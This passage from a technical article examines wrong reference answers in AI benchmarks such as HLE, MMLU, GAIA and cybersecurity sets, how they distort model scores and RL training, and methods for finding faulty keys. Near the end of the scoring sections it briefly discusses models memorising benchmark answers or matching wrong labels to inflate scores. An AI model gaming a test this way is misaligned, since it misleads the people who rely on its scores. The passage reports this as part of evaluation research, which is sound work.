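where P_target(t) and P_draft(t) are the probabilities that the two models give the token. If the target considers the token at least as likely as the draft did, it always accepts. If it considers the token half as likely, it accepts half the time.

The question is what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check where the same model plays both roles. HLE's reference answer was "less than 1". Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because two identical models give any given token the same probability, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.

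The original explanation relied on a hardware detail. A graphics processor uses one multiplication routine when a model handles a single token and another when it handles several together. The routines round numbers slightly differently, so the same model can produce slightly different probabilities in its two roles.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. In its draft role, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6001 and 0.3999, and in its target role 0.5999 and 0.4001. (These numbers are invented.) The target always accepts the second token but sometimes rejects the first, so the overall acceptance rate is

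0.6001 × (0.5999 / 0.6001) + 0.3999 = 0.9998

An engineer who ran the check on such a system would see a rate just below 1, which matches the original reference answer. Zhai and colleagues object that this answer confuses a property of the algorithm with numerical noise. Their answer is right for the algorithm in theory, and the original is right for many real systems. The wording fits both readings, since "sanity check" suggests a real system and "expected acceptance rate" suggests the theory.

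The question seems to be more at fault than the answer. Zhai and colleagues classed this case as an incorrect answer, although they have a category for questions that allow more than one interpretation. Their revision also doesn't fix the problem, because a judge that follows the old reference rejects "exactly 1" and a judge that follows the new one rejects "slightly less than 1".

Other corrections leave much less room for dispute. One mathematics question asks for the dimension of a space in algebraic geometry, H⁰(ℙⁿ, Ω¹(2)). This space can be described as the set of square tables of numbers A, with n + 1 rows and columns, for which

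xᵀAx = 0

for every list of numbers x. The condition forces each entry on the diagonal to be zero and each entry below the diagonal to be the negative of its mirror image above. Only the entries above the diagonal are free, and there are n(n + 1)/2 of them. This is the revised answer. The original formula disagreed with direct counts for small values of n, so the reference was simply wrong.

### Objections to the audits

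The speculative decoding case shows how much an error rate depends on what counts as wrong. A strict count would include only references that are false on every reasonable reading. A broader count would add incomplete references, ambiguous questions and answers that depend on an unstated convention. Both counts matter to people who use AI judges, but only the strict one measures how often HLE's contributors were mistaken.

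AI assistance may also bias the results. In HLE-Verified, experts used models' answers to help decide which questions to re-examine, and the model that proposed repairs was given earlier models' responses. If several models make the same mistake, the experts may be more inclined to adopt it as the corrected answer, and models would then get credit for the shared error. Zhai and colleagues say they treated agreement between models as a signal, not proof, and left the decisions to people. A stronger check would be to have specialists solve a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the original answer, the revised answer or any model's work.

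A similar concern applies to FutureHouse's agent, because a literature search can miss an unusual source that supports the official answer. Human experts also assessed the questions, which reduces the risk, but an expert who reads the agent's evidence first is not fully independent of it.

The auditors also have interests in the outcome. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, most of them outside its Qwen team but several within it, and one of the seven models they tested was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They could have favoured that model unintentionally, for example by looking harder at questions it had failed. The results show no clear sign of this, since the order of the models did not change and Qwen's gain was smaller than most. Zhai and colleagues also published the revised items with notes on the changes, so others can check them. The organisers of HLE have a reason to defend the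 benchmark, and FutureHouse used and promoted its own agent in its audit.

None of these objections brings the error rate close to zero. Even the organisers' estimate of 15.4% would mean about 385 disputed items in the public set.

### Error rates in other benchmarks

Benchmarks built without filtering out questions that models could answer often have lower error rates. In the best-known audit, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) examined 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and estimated that about 6.5% of the exam's questions contain an error. The rate reached 57% in virology, so an exam with a low average error rate can still have a subject that is barely usable.

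*Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) reports a similar rate in Arabic benchmarks that the team prepared for testing its own language models. Three AI judges reviewed the items in 15 benchmark sets, and the team removed the 5.3% that all three flagged. One reference answer gave the number of NATO members as 15, which was right until Spain joined in 1982; there are now 32. Another item, about Arab culture, offered three equally plausible options but accepted only one. Requiring all three judges to agree reduces false alarms but leaves in any error that one of them misses.

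Answers go out of date especially quickly in GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks often require AI assistants to search the web. *GAIA-Verified* lists 27 of GAIA's 165 validation tasks as defective. The auditors could correct the wrong reference answers for nine of these and removed the other 18, some of which were correct when written but relied on web pages that had since changed or disappeared.

Some auditors check only the questions that look suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models' statistical reasoning, reviewed the multiple-choice questions where at most one model had matched the reference answer. It found two wrong references, both in a high-school exam. One listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. This search is efficient because, when models can answer most sound questions, the ones they all miss are more likely to have wrong references. HLE's filter concentrates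 errors for the same reason. But the search can't find a wrong reference that two or more models match, so the true number of errors may be higher.

The table also includes the faults in Omni-MATH and MT-Bench that Ballon and colleagues and Krumdick and colleagues found.

| Benchmark | Faults found | What the auditors counted | How they chose the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 6.5% | Errors in the question or answer | Random sample from each subject |
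| 15 Arabic benchmark sets | 5.3% | Items that all three AI judges flagged | All items |
| GAIA, validation tasks | 27 of 165 (16.4%) | Defective tasks, including 9 corrected references | All items |
| Statistics exams, multiple-choice questions | 2 of 73 (2.7%) | Wrong references | Suspicious: at most one model matched the reference |
| Omni-MATH | 11 of 100 | Wrong or incomplete references | Suspicious: two judges disagreed |
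| MT-Bench, mathematics and reasoning | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | Wrong or inconsistent references | All items |

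## How wrong references change a model's score

A wrong reference lowers a model's score only if the model answered correctly and the judge followed the reference. It can also raise the score by giving the model a point for a wrong answer. An answer key with 18% wrong references therefore does not lower every model's score by 18 points. A short formula combines these effects, and we can compare it with measurements from the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

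### A formula for the reported score

The reported score S depends on four quantities:

- a, the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of questions it actually answers correctly
- w, the share of references that are wrong
- f, the probability that the judge follows a wrong reference
- m, the probability that a wrong response happens to match a wrong reference

When the reference is right, the model earns a point for each correct response, which contributes (1 − w)a. When the reference is wrong, a correct response earns a point only if the judge overrules the reference, and a wrong response earns one only if it matches the reference and the judge follows it. Together,

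S = (1 − w)a + w[(1 − f)a + f·m·(1 − a)]

The formula assumes that the judge makes no mistakes when the reference is right or when it overrules a wrong reference. It also assumes that the model is equally accurate on questions with right and wrong references.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 18% of its references are wrong (w). On those questions, the judge rejects 90% of correct responses (f) and accepts the 5% of wrong responses that match the reference (m). The 18% is close to the rate at which experts disputed HLE's biology, chemistry and health answers, and the other values are illustrative. A model with a true accuracy of 90% earns 738 points on the 820 questions with correct references. It also answers 162 of the other 180 correctly, but the judge accepts only about 16 of those responses. About one of its 18 wrong responses to these questions matches the reference and earns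 a point. The model's total is about 755 points, or 75.5%.

A perfect model would score 1 − wf, or 83.8%. Rearranging the formula shows what happens to the gap between two models:

S = wfm + [1 − wf(1 + m)]a

With these values, the number in square brackets is 0.83, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.3. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders used in training, uses an equation of the same form. It has a false acceptance rate in place of wfm and a false rejection rate in place of wf.

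The next table varies f, keeping w at 18% and m at 5%.

| Judge follows wrong references | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| 50% of the time | 72.9% | 81.9% | 91.0% |
| 90% of the time | 67.2% | 75.5% | 83.8% |
| Always | 65.8% | 73.9% | 82.0% |

A less obedient judge looks better in every column because the formula assumes that the judge overrules only wrong references. In practice, it may overrule some right ones too. Reducing f from 100% to 90% adds 1.6 points to the score of the model with 90% true accuracy. If the judge also began rejecting 2% of the correct responses to questions with right references, the model would lose 1.5 of those points.

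### Scores on HLE before and after correction

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions in the original HLE and in their corrected version. Scores were 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where they had changed the question or the answer. The table shows the seven models for which they list full results. Each score averages five attempts per question, graded against either the original or the revised answers.

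| Model | All questions: original | All questions: corrected | Revised questions: original | Revised questions: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
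| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

(Some gains differ by up to a point between the paper's text and its table. The identical original scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking may be a copying error.)

The overall gains are smaller because most of the questions and answers stayed the same. For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the revised ones, which suggests that about 26% of the questions were revised.

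The formula somewhat overestimates the effect. If f is 90% and m is 5%, it predicts that a model with 50% true accuracy will score about 7% on questions with wrong references, but the models averaged 14% on the revised questions before correction. One likely reason is that some revisions only clarified the question or its notation, so the original reference was already right. In other cases, the judge may have overruled a wrong reference, or a model may have given the same wrong answer as the reference.

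### Why the gaps between models did not grow

Several gaps between models on HLE shrank after the wrong references were corrected. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, and its lead over Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 20.5 to 19.2. According to the formula, the gaps should have widened, because wrong references compress them.

The assumption of equal accuracy on all questions fails. If the estimate of 26% is right, Grok's scores imply that it answered about 24% of the unrevised questions correctly, compared with 43% of the revised ones after correction. Gemini's figures are 48% and 49%. The revised questions were apparently easier for the weaker models, so the errors lowered those models' scores more.

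HLE's filter could explain this, since it removed most easy questions but kept those with wrong references. Once their references are corrected, these questions are easier than most of the exam. The unrevised group also includes the questions that Zhai and colleagues could not settle. Some of these may still have wrong references, which would lower scores on that group.

The order of the models stayed the same on the full set, apart from the tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine. Errors in the answer key can therefore distort a comparison of a model's strengths even when they don't change the overall ranking.

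### Confidence and calibration

Models taking HLE also give a confidence level with each answer, and calibration error measures how far that confidence is from their accuracy. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after correction, and the error fell for every other model in the table too.

Much of this improvement can occur without any change in the model's behaviour. Suppose a model reports 78% confidence on average and the original key marks 14% of its answers correct, so it appears overconfident by 64 points. If the corrected key marks 52% correct, the gap falls to 26 points, though the model's answers and confidence haven't changed. Errors in the key therefore caused some of the apparent overconfidence on HLE.

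Confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model, on questions whose faulty wording had been corrected. Zhai and colleagues suggest that low confidence could help identify such questions. It is less useful for finding a wrong reference attached to a clear question, because the model isn't given the reference, so the error doesn't lower its confidence.

### How much of the gain comes from rewriting

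The gains of 30 to 40 points reflect repaired questions as well as correct answers that were wrongly rejected before. In one chemistry question, incorrect molecular masses made the problem impossible to solve. The experts corrected the masses so that three protein units and three lipid molecules together weigh 101,553 daltons (the unit of molecular mass), which identifies the lipid as cardiolipin. A model that solves the corrected question gains a point, but this doesn't reverse a false rejection, because the original question had no correct answer.

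The auditors' use of models' answers may also have inflated the gains. They were more likely to notice a wrong reference if most models contradicted it than if most models matched it. Correcting the first kind raises scores, while correcting the second would lower them.

Zhai and colleagues recorded whether each revision changed the question, the answer or both. Rescoring only the questions whose wording did not change would separate the effect of wrong references from the effect of rewriting questions, but it would not correct for the audit being more likely to find some errors than others.

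### When errors do not cancel between models

If f and m are the same for every model, and each model is equally accurate on all questions, the formula preserves the models' ranking. The wrong references mainly make some questions useless for comparing models. With the values above, comparing two models on the same questions would take roughly 20% more questions to be as reliable as with a correct key.

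Wrong references can change how models rank if one model matches them more often than another. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 70%, but when they err on a question with a wrong reference, one gives the same wrong answer as the reference 5% of the time and the other 50%. They would score 58.9% and 61.1%. The second model would still tie with the first if its true accuracy were only about 67%. A model could match wrong references often if it makes the same mistakes as the key's author, as a model might on the original MT-Bench key, which GPT-4 wrote.

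Memorising the reference answers has a larger effect. A model that reproduced all 1,000 references in the earlier example would get 180 questions wrong, a true accuracy of 82%, but would score 98.2%. A model that answered every question correctly would score 83.8%. A score well above 1 − wf is therefore a reason to suspect that a model is matching wrong references, though it could also mean that the estimate of w or f is too high.

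Models can learn a benchmark's wrong labels from other datasets that contain the same errors. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that benchmark builders copy wrong labels from older datasets into new ones, and that some models agree unusually often with the wrong labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) describes a similar pattern in image classifiers that Northcutt and colleagues studied in 2021, and attributes it to larger models reproducing more of the systematic errors in their training labels. Correcting the labels did not change the rankings on two full test sets, but the smaller ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share of originally mislabelled images in the test rose by 6 percentage points.

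Other benchmarks give mixed results, though none of these comparisons depends on an AI judge. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a test about objects in images. The ranking stayed fairly stable overall, but two versions of the model InternVL2.5 fell to the bottom. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected questions that ask a system to write a database query, and the rankings before and after correction were only weakly correlated. On three of the questions, the correction reversed the comparison between two systems, because one system's answer was now marked right instead of wrong and the other's was marked wrong instead of right.

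### Training a model on wrong references

Developers also use verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model answers each training question several times, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. A wrong reference can change what the model learns as well as its score.

In a common method called GRPO, the strength of the adjustment depends on how a response compares with the others to the same question:

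A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where r is the response's reward, 1 or 0. Suppose a model gives eight responses. Five are correct, two match a wrong reference and one is wrong in another way. If the grader follows the reference, only the two matching responses earn a reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the two matching responses and −0.6 for all the others, including the correct ones. Training pushes the model toward the error. If no response matched the wrong reference, all eight would receive zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

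Rewards can be much more accurate than the reference answers used to compute them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's most common answer as the reference. At the start of training, only 37% of these references were right, but 92% of the rewards were right, because most wrong responses did not match the wrong references.

#### The "Spurious Rewards" experiment

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training a model with an answer key made entirely of wrong answers could work almost as well as training it with a correct one. They sampled 64 responses to each training question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and kept only the questions where the most common answer differed from the original key. They then rewarded the model for giving those supposedly wrong answers. An automatic answer-matching program, not an AI judge, computed the rewards.

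Training Qwen on wrong answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points with the original answer key. Random rewards added 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained on the wrong answers. Shao and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains to training that amplified an existing habit of reasoning in computer code, and warn that such gains may not reflect real improvement in ability.

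Later work challenged the result in several ways. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that the paper understated the untrained model's score. *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the experiment, gives the paper's figure as 49.4% and the critics' as 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, training on wrong answers would have raised the score by about 9 points, and training on the original key by about 14.

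Qwen had also probably seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. A formula measured how close each answer was to the reference, so this experiment had no AI judge either.

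#### Keys that are actually wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in the "Spurious Rewards" data were correct. They had been marked wrong because some original references listed only one of several valid answers and the matching program missed some equivalent expressions. The experiment therefore rewarded some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

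Zhu and Kang removed these answers and trained the same model again. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than a model trained with correct references, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. This suggests that the wrong references mainly taught the model how to present its answers. The drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

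The model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong key than from the correct one. The wrong answers were its own common mistakes, so it matched them easily, and m in the score formula was high. Five modified training methods, including one that was given the true error rate, did not make up for the wrong references.

Training on real errors also made models less accurate. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 database-query questions and trained five models on the original and corrected versions. On a corrected test, the models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version than when trained on the corrected one. The training rewards came from running the queries and comparing the results.

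Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models tolerated more wrong references. They replaced some of the reference answers with each model's most common wrong answer and automatically checked responses against the altered set. With up to 30% wrong references, most models performed close to those trained on the correct answers. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since a loss of a few points can still count as "close". Some of the replacement answers may also have been correct, as in the "Spurious Rewards" data.

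None of these training experiments used an AI judge to compute rewards. A judge that sometimes rejected a wrong reference could reduce the harm, but *ExpRL* (2026) suggests that the benefit would be limited. When Qwen3-4B scored mathematics responses to provide a training signal, its rate of misplaced scores was 17.8% with a correct reference, 39.2% with none and 50.4% with a wrong one. On programming tasks, the rates were similar in all three conditions, probably because the judge could tell from the code and the task description whether a program was correct.

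## Whether AI judges can find wrong references

Correcting the wrong references would remove these distortions, but someone has to find them first. An AI judge could notice a wrong reference while it grades a response, but most benchmark designers instruct their judges not to try. A model could also search the answer key for errors before anyone uses it. Several research groups have tried this, and their searches find real errors but also flag many correct references.

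### What benchmarks tell their judges

In the official HLE prompt, Phan and colleagues instruct the judge to extract the final answer from the response, explain whether it differs meaningfully from the reference answer, and reply yes or no. They also forbid the judge to solve the problem or dispute the reference.

The judge prompt for BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark that asks models to find obscure facts on the web, has the same prohibitions. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese-language counterpart, reprints the prompt, which describes the reference as "precise and unambiguous". The judge must answer no if it finds any inconsistency or ambiguity, so doubts count against the response. Newer benchmarks still use this wording, including *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), whose judge is GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

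SimpleQA's judge has a third verdict, "not attempted", but it describes the response, not the reference. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, gives this verdict to the answer "around 100k" when the reference is an exact figure, because the answer neither confirms nor contradicts that figure. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, changes the prompt to handle longer responses but keeps the same three verdicts.

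Some judges also lack the evidence needed to spot an error. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, the judge does not see the pictures or videos the questions are about. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026), a revised benchmark of questions about long documents, the judge never reads the documents.

| Benchmark | Possible verdicts | Instruction about the reference |
|---|---|---|
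| HLE, BrowseComp, LiveBrowseComp | Match or no match | Do not solve the problem or argue for another answer |
| SimpleQA | Correct, incorrect, not attempted | The reference is the "gold target" |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Met or unmet, for each criterion | Treat the reference as the truth if the response disagrees |
| MMLongBench-Doc-V2 | Same meaning or not, plus a note if the response declines to answer | Treat the reference as correct |

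None of these prompts includes a verdict for reporting a wrong reference. A judge that detected one could only mention it in its explanation, which a scoring program ignores.

### Why designers forbid disputes

Designers have practical reasons for these rules. Zhang argues that a judge with access to the documents would fail on scanned pages and damaged text, then flag correct responses as containing invented facts. A judge that sees only the two answers cannot make that mistake or invent a new correct answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* likewise aims to keep the judge from deciding for itself what a picture shows. Lee and colleagues also count overruling the reference as a failure.

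The altered puzzles in *Recitation over Reasoning* illustrate the risk of letting judges dispute reference answers. In a familiar problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Leading models of early 2025 scored on average 52 percentage points lower on the altered text problems than on the originals, and the best model solved only 30% of the altered ones. A judge that solved these problems itself would have disputed many correct references.

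A few prompts leave the judge more freedom. *RefGrader* (2025) describes a judge for mathematical proofs whose prompt calls the reference "official and fully verified" but requires the judge to assess any different line of reasoning on its own merits. This protects a student who finds another valid proof, but it gives the judge no reason to doubt the reference.

In *What a difference two years make* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marks handwritten physics exams using a 25-page document of questions, worked solutions and marking rules. The prompt explains how to handle ambiguities and inconsistencies in this material. These instructions help only if the model notices a problem, and a worked solution can be wrong without contradicting anything else in the document.

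AI judges often don't notice that a reference is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five judges were given a deliberately false solution when marking students' physics answers. The researchers compared the judges' marks with the majority mark of human markers, which should be close to the correct mark. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (the largest possible gap), the average error was 0.22 for Gemini, 0.25 for Claude, 0.37 for DeepSeek, and 0.38 for GPT-5.2 and Grok. Individual human markers differed from their own majority by 0.05. Every judge did worse with the false solution than with none.

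Combining the five judges into a committee didn't reduce the error, which was 0.32, the same as the average of its members. Many of the committee's errors were between 0.8 and 1.0. In these cases it gave almost no marks to a correct answer because the answer differed from the false solution.

### A verdict for suspect references

No published experiment appears to have let a judge flag a reference as suspect during ordinary grading, then counted how many wrong references it caught and how many right ones it questioned. The closest test is by Shah and colleagues, whose judges could report a conflict between the record and the documents, though three of the four rarely or never did. In a study by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes overruled a wrong reference unprompted, but they did not count the cases, so this study gives no detection rate either.

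Both rates matter, because most references in a typical key are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 references are wrong, and a judge flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It raises 30 justified alarms and about 48 false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are justified is

ed / (ed + (1 − e)a)

where e is the share of references that are wrong, d the share of wrong references that the judge flags and a the share of right references that it flags. Here the result is 39%. If the judge flagged only 1% of the right references, it would be 76%.

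Allowing a separate "suspect" verdict would at least be safer than letting the judge silently overrule the reference. When a judge marks a response correct because it distrusts the reference, a false alarm changes the model's score without anyone knowing. If the judge instead gave the verdict that the reference implies and added a flag, someone would only have to spend time checking the false alarm. It is an open question whether this option would also make judges less reliable at ordinary matching.

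### Cybersecurity questions on which models outvote the key

A model that searches for wrong references before grading does not have these constraints. It can take as long as it needs, look things up and leave the verdict open. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) reports the largest such search, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total.

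Ten models answered the questions. The auditors flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. They flagged 1,140 questions, about 2% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these by searching official sources, such as the US National Vulnerability Database and published internet standards. It could also consult software makers' security notices, but official records took precedence if the two conflicted.

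| GPT-5.4's finding | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key is right | 653 | 65.4% |
| The key is wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key and the models' answer are both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

So it took about four checks to find each wrong reference. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 findings, chosen to include all four kinds, and confirmed 46 of them. Of the other four, two were GPT-5.4's mistakes, and the cited evidence was not enough to decide the last two. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94% of the sample (kappa 0.68).

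One confirmed error in the reference answers can be checked by addition. The question is about the total length of an internet data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The key gives 60 bytes, but most models answered 52, which is correct because the technical standard defines the total length as header plus content.

Other findings are less clear. One question asks for the severity rating of a software flaw. The key gives 9.8 out of 10, the score if an attacker could read data, change data and shut the system down. Most models answered 7.5, the score if an attacker could only shut the system down. The official database lists both scores, 9.8 from its own staff and 7.5 from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. GPT-5.4 favored CISA's score because the flaw's description mentions only a shutdown. That argument is reasonable, but the key did match an official source.

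In another case, the published evidence doesn't support GPT-5.4's finding that the key is incomplete. The question asks which of four statements about a web application's security are true. The key lists A and D, and most models chose all four. The source GPT-5.4 quoted supports statement A, which the key already includes. A person therefore needs to compare the quotation with the claim in automated findings.

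### Why most flags were false alarms

Models often agree on a wrong answer. Almost 90% of the flags came from two benchmarks, AthenaBench (795) and SecEval (216). More than 95% of AthenaBench's questions require analysis, such as rating a flaw from its description, and models can easily make the same misjudgment. SecEval's flags probably arose because many of its questions have several correct options, but their wording often led models to pick just one. If half the models picked the same one, the rule would flag the question even though the answer key was right.

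The ten models also provide fewer than ten independent judgments, because two belong to the same developer's Primus series and two others are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Models that share training data or ancestry can make the same errors.

The smaller search in *Beyond Accuracy* also raised false alarms. Apart from the two with wrong references, the flagged statistics questions were difficult, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models had not seen.

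### Errors that the vote cannot reveal

The auditors found that 23.8% of the flags they checked were justified. Berriche and colleagues warn that this is not the share of references that are wrong. The 238 confirmed errors are about 0.5% of all the questions, but the auditors didn't check the roughly 47,500 questions that the vote left unflagged.

Voting misses a wrong reference whenever most models agree with it. If most models had also answered 60 to the packet question, their answer would have matched the key and the error would have gone unnoticed. Voting also misses a wrong reference if the models' answers vary so much that no single alternative gets half the votes, or if only a few strong models know the right answer.

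A random sample of unflagged questions would show how much the vote misses. Suppose experts checked 300 of them and found three wrong references. That 1% would correspond to about 475 errors among all the unflagged questions, twice as many as the search confirmed. (The sample is invented, and three errors would give only a rough estimate.)

### Statistical signals from right and wrong answers

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used a method from school testing that doesn't look at the answers at all. It needs only a table of which models each question marked right or wrong. The starting assumption is that a benchmark measures a single ability, so that a model's chance of being marked right on a question is

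P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The chance rises with ability on every question. Strong models should therefore do better than weak ones on each question, and results on any two questions should be positively correlated.

A wrong reference can reverse this pattern. Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a whole test, but on one question only the two weakest match the reference answer. The correlation between scores on that question and total scores is −0.87. Perhaps the three strongest models answered correctly and the two weakest gave the same wrong answer as the reference.

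The signal disappears when no model matches the wrong reference, because a question that every model fails has no correlation with anything. HLE's filter lets through this kind of error. A vote can catch such a question if enough models give the same alternative answer, so the two methods complement each other.

For each of nine benchmarks, experts reviewed the 50 questions with the most suspicious correlations. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real flaw. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the expert found 16 flawed questions that an earlier revision had missed. The method found more flaws when it had results from more models and more developers. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

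The 84% counts every kind of flaw, including ambiguous questions and faulty grading. One flagged question, from a safety benchmark, asks in Australian slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores than those that understood it. In a Thai exam question, a scanning error turned the number seven into three, which removed the correct option. The correlation can expose problems like these, but a person still has to work out what went wrong.

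### OpenAI's o1 as a reviewer

The same researchers had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions. For each, o1 saw the question, the reference and several models' responses. It had to decide whether the question was valid and, if not, whether the problem was ambiguous wording, an incorrect key or a grading fault. This is close to a "reference suspect" verdict, although o1 was reviewing the benchmark and not scoring a model.

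When o1 called a question invalid, it was right 98% of the time. But of the roughly 30 invalid questions that human inspection found, about 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had an incorrect key. In one typical case, the answer was $7, and the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". An AI judge would probably have accepted both. The 98% therefore mostly measures o1's skill at spotting an over-strict program. With only one incorrect key among the 100 questions, the test can't show how well o1 finds wrong references.

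### Replacing the other options with cities

In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (August 2026) tried a different test. They kept the key's answer to each multiple-choice question but replaced the other options with city names. This should make the key's answer obvious, so a question that models still get wrong deserves a closer look. They used three small models and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%, which left 30 questions to review.

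The replacement itself had spoiled 21 of these 30. For example, if a question asks which option is not a gas, any city is a correct answer. The other nine had possible faults, and three of those were wrong references.

To measure how much the method missed, Song and Park used 373 MMLU exam questions that experts had already checked. The experts had found nine flawed. The city test flagged two questions, both flawed, so its precision (the share of flagged questions that are flawed) was 100% and its recall (the share of flawed questions that are flagged) was 22%. Adding the flags from GPT-4o-mini, which looked for unclear questions and options, brought the total to 11 flags, four of them correct, for a precision of 36% and a recall of 44%. With only nine known flaws, catching one more would raise recall by 11 points, and Song and Park treat the figures as rough indications.

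The method is inherently weak at finding wrong references. In the packet question, it would keep the wrong answer of 60 and replace the right answer of 52 with a city. Any competent model would then choose 60, and the question would pass. The test can expose a wrong reference only if the models choose an unrelated city over the reference's answer.

### Confident answers that scored zero

Zhang searched for errors in MMLongBench-Doc with a single system that answers questions about documents. Zhang started with the questions where the system's answer was confident but wrong according to the key, then compared the answers with the documents and corrected 106 of the 1,082 items.

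| Problem | Items |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 26 |
| Defective question | 19 |
| Ambiguous question | 19 |
| Incomplete answer | 16 |
| Key calls the question unanswerable, but the document answers it | 14 |
| Document missing from the collection | 10 |
| Key gives an answer that the document does not support | 2 |

By the definitions used here, 42 of these items had a wrong reference and 16 had an incomplete one. Several were small slips. One question asks for the percentage change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods, which fell from 156 to 62. The change is

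(62 − 156) / 156 ≈ −60.3%

but the key left out the minus sign. In another case, the key counted 17 entries in a troubleshooting table that has 15, because some entries ran over two lines.

Zhang acknowledges that the search covered a biased selection and that the benchmark's overall error rate is still unknown. On about 95 other items, a capable system disagreed with the reference answer, but Zhang couldn't prove the reference wrong, so it stayed unchanged.

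The searches count different things, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

| Search | How it chose questions | Questions reviewed | Wrong or incomplete references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berriche and colleagues | At least half of the models gave the same other answer | 998 | 254 |
| Truong and colleagues, with o1 | First 100 in the benchmark | 100 | About 1 |
| Song and Park | Models failed even against city names | 30 | 3 |
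| Zhang | One system's confident answers scored zero | Not a fixed number | 58 |

### A procedure for checking a key

These results support a procedure with five steps.

1. Flag questions on which many models give the same answer and the key gives another. Experts can't solve every question in a large benchmark, and disagreement picks out a small group that is much more likely to contain errors. Add a random sample of unflagged questions, because otherwise nobody will know how many errors the models share with the key.

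2. Have a model or an expert solve each selected question without seeing the key. Zhai and colleagues did this in their audit of HLE, where the models' prompt contained only the question. Someone who sees a proposed answer tends to find reasons for it, as the reference writer did in Ma and colleagues' tests of tool calls.

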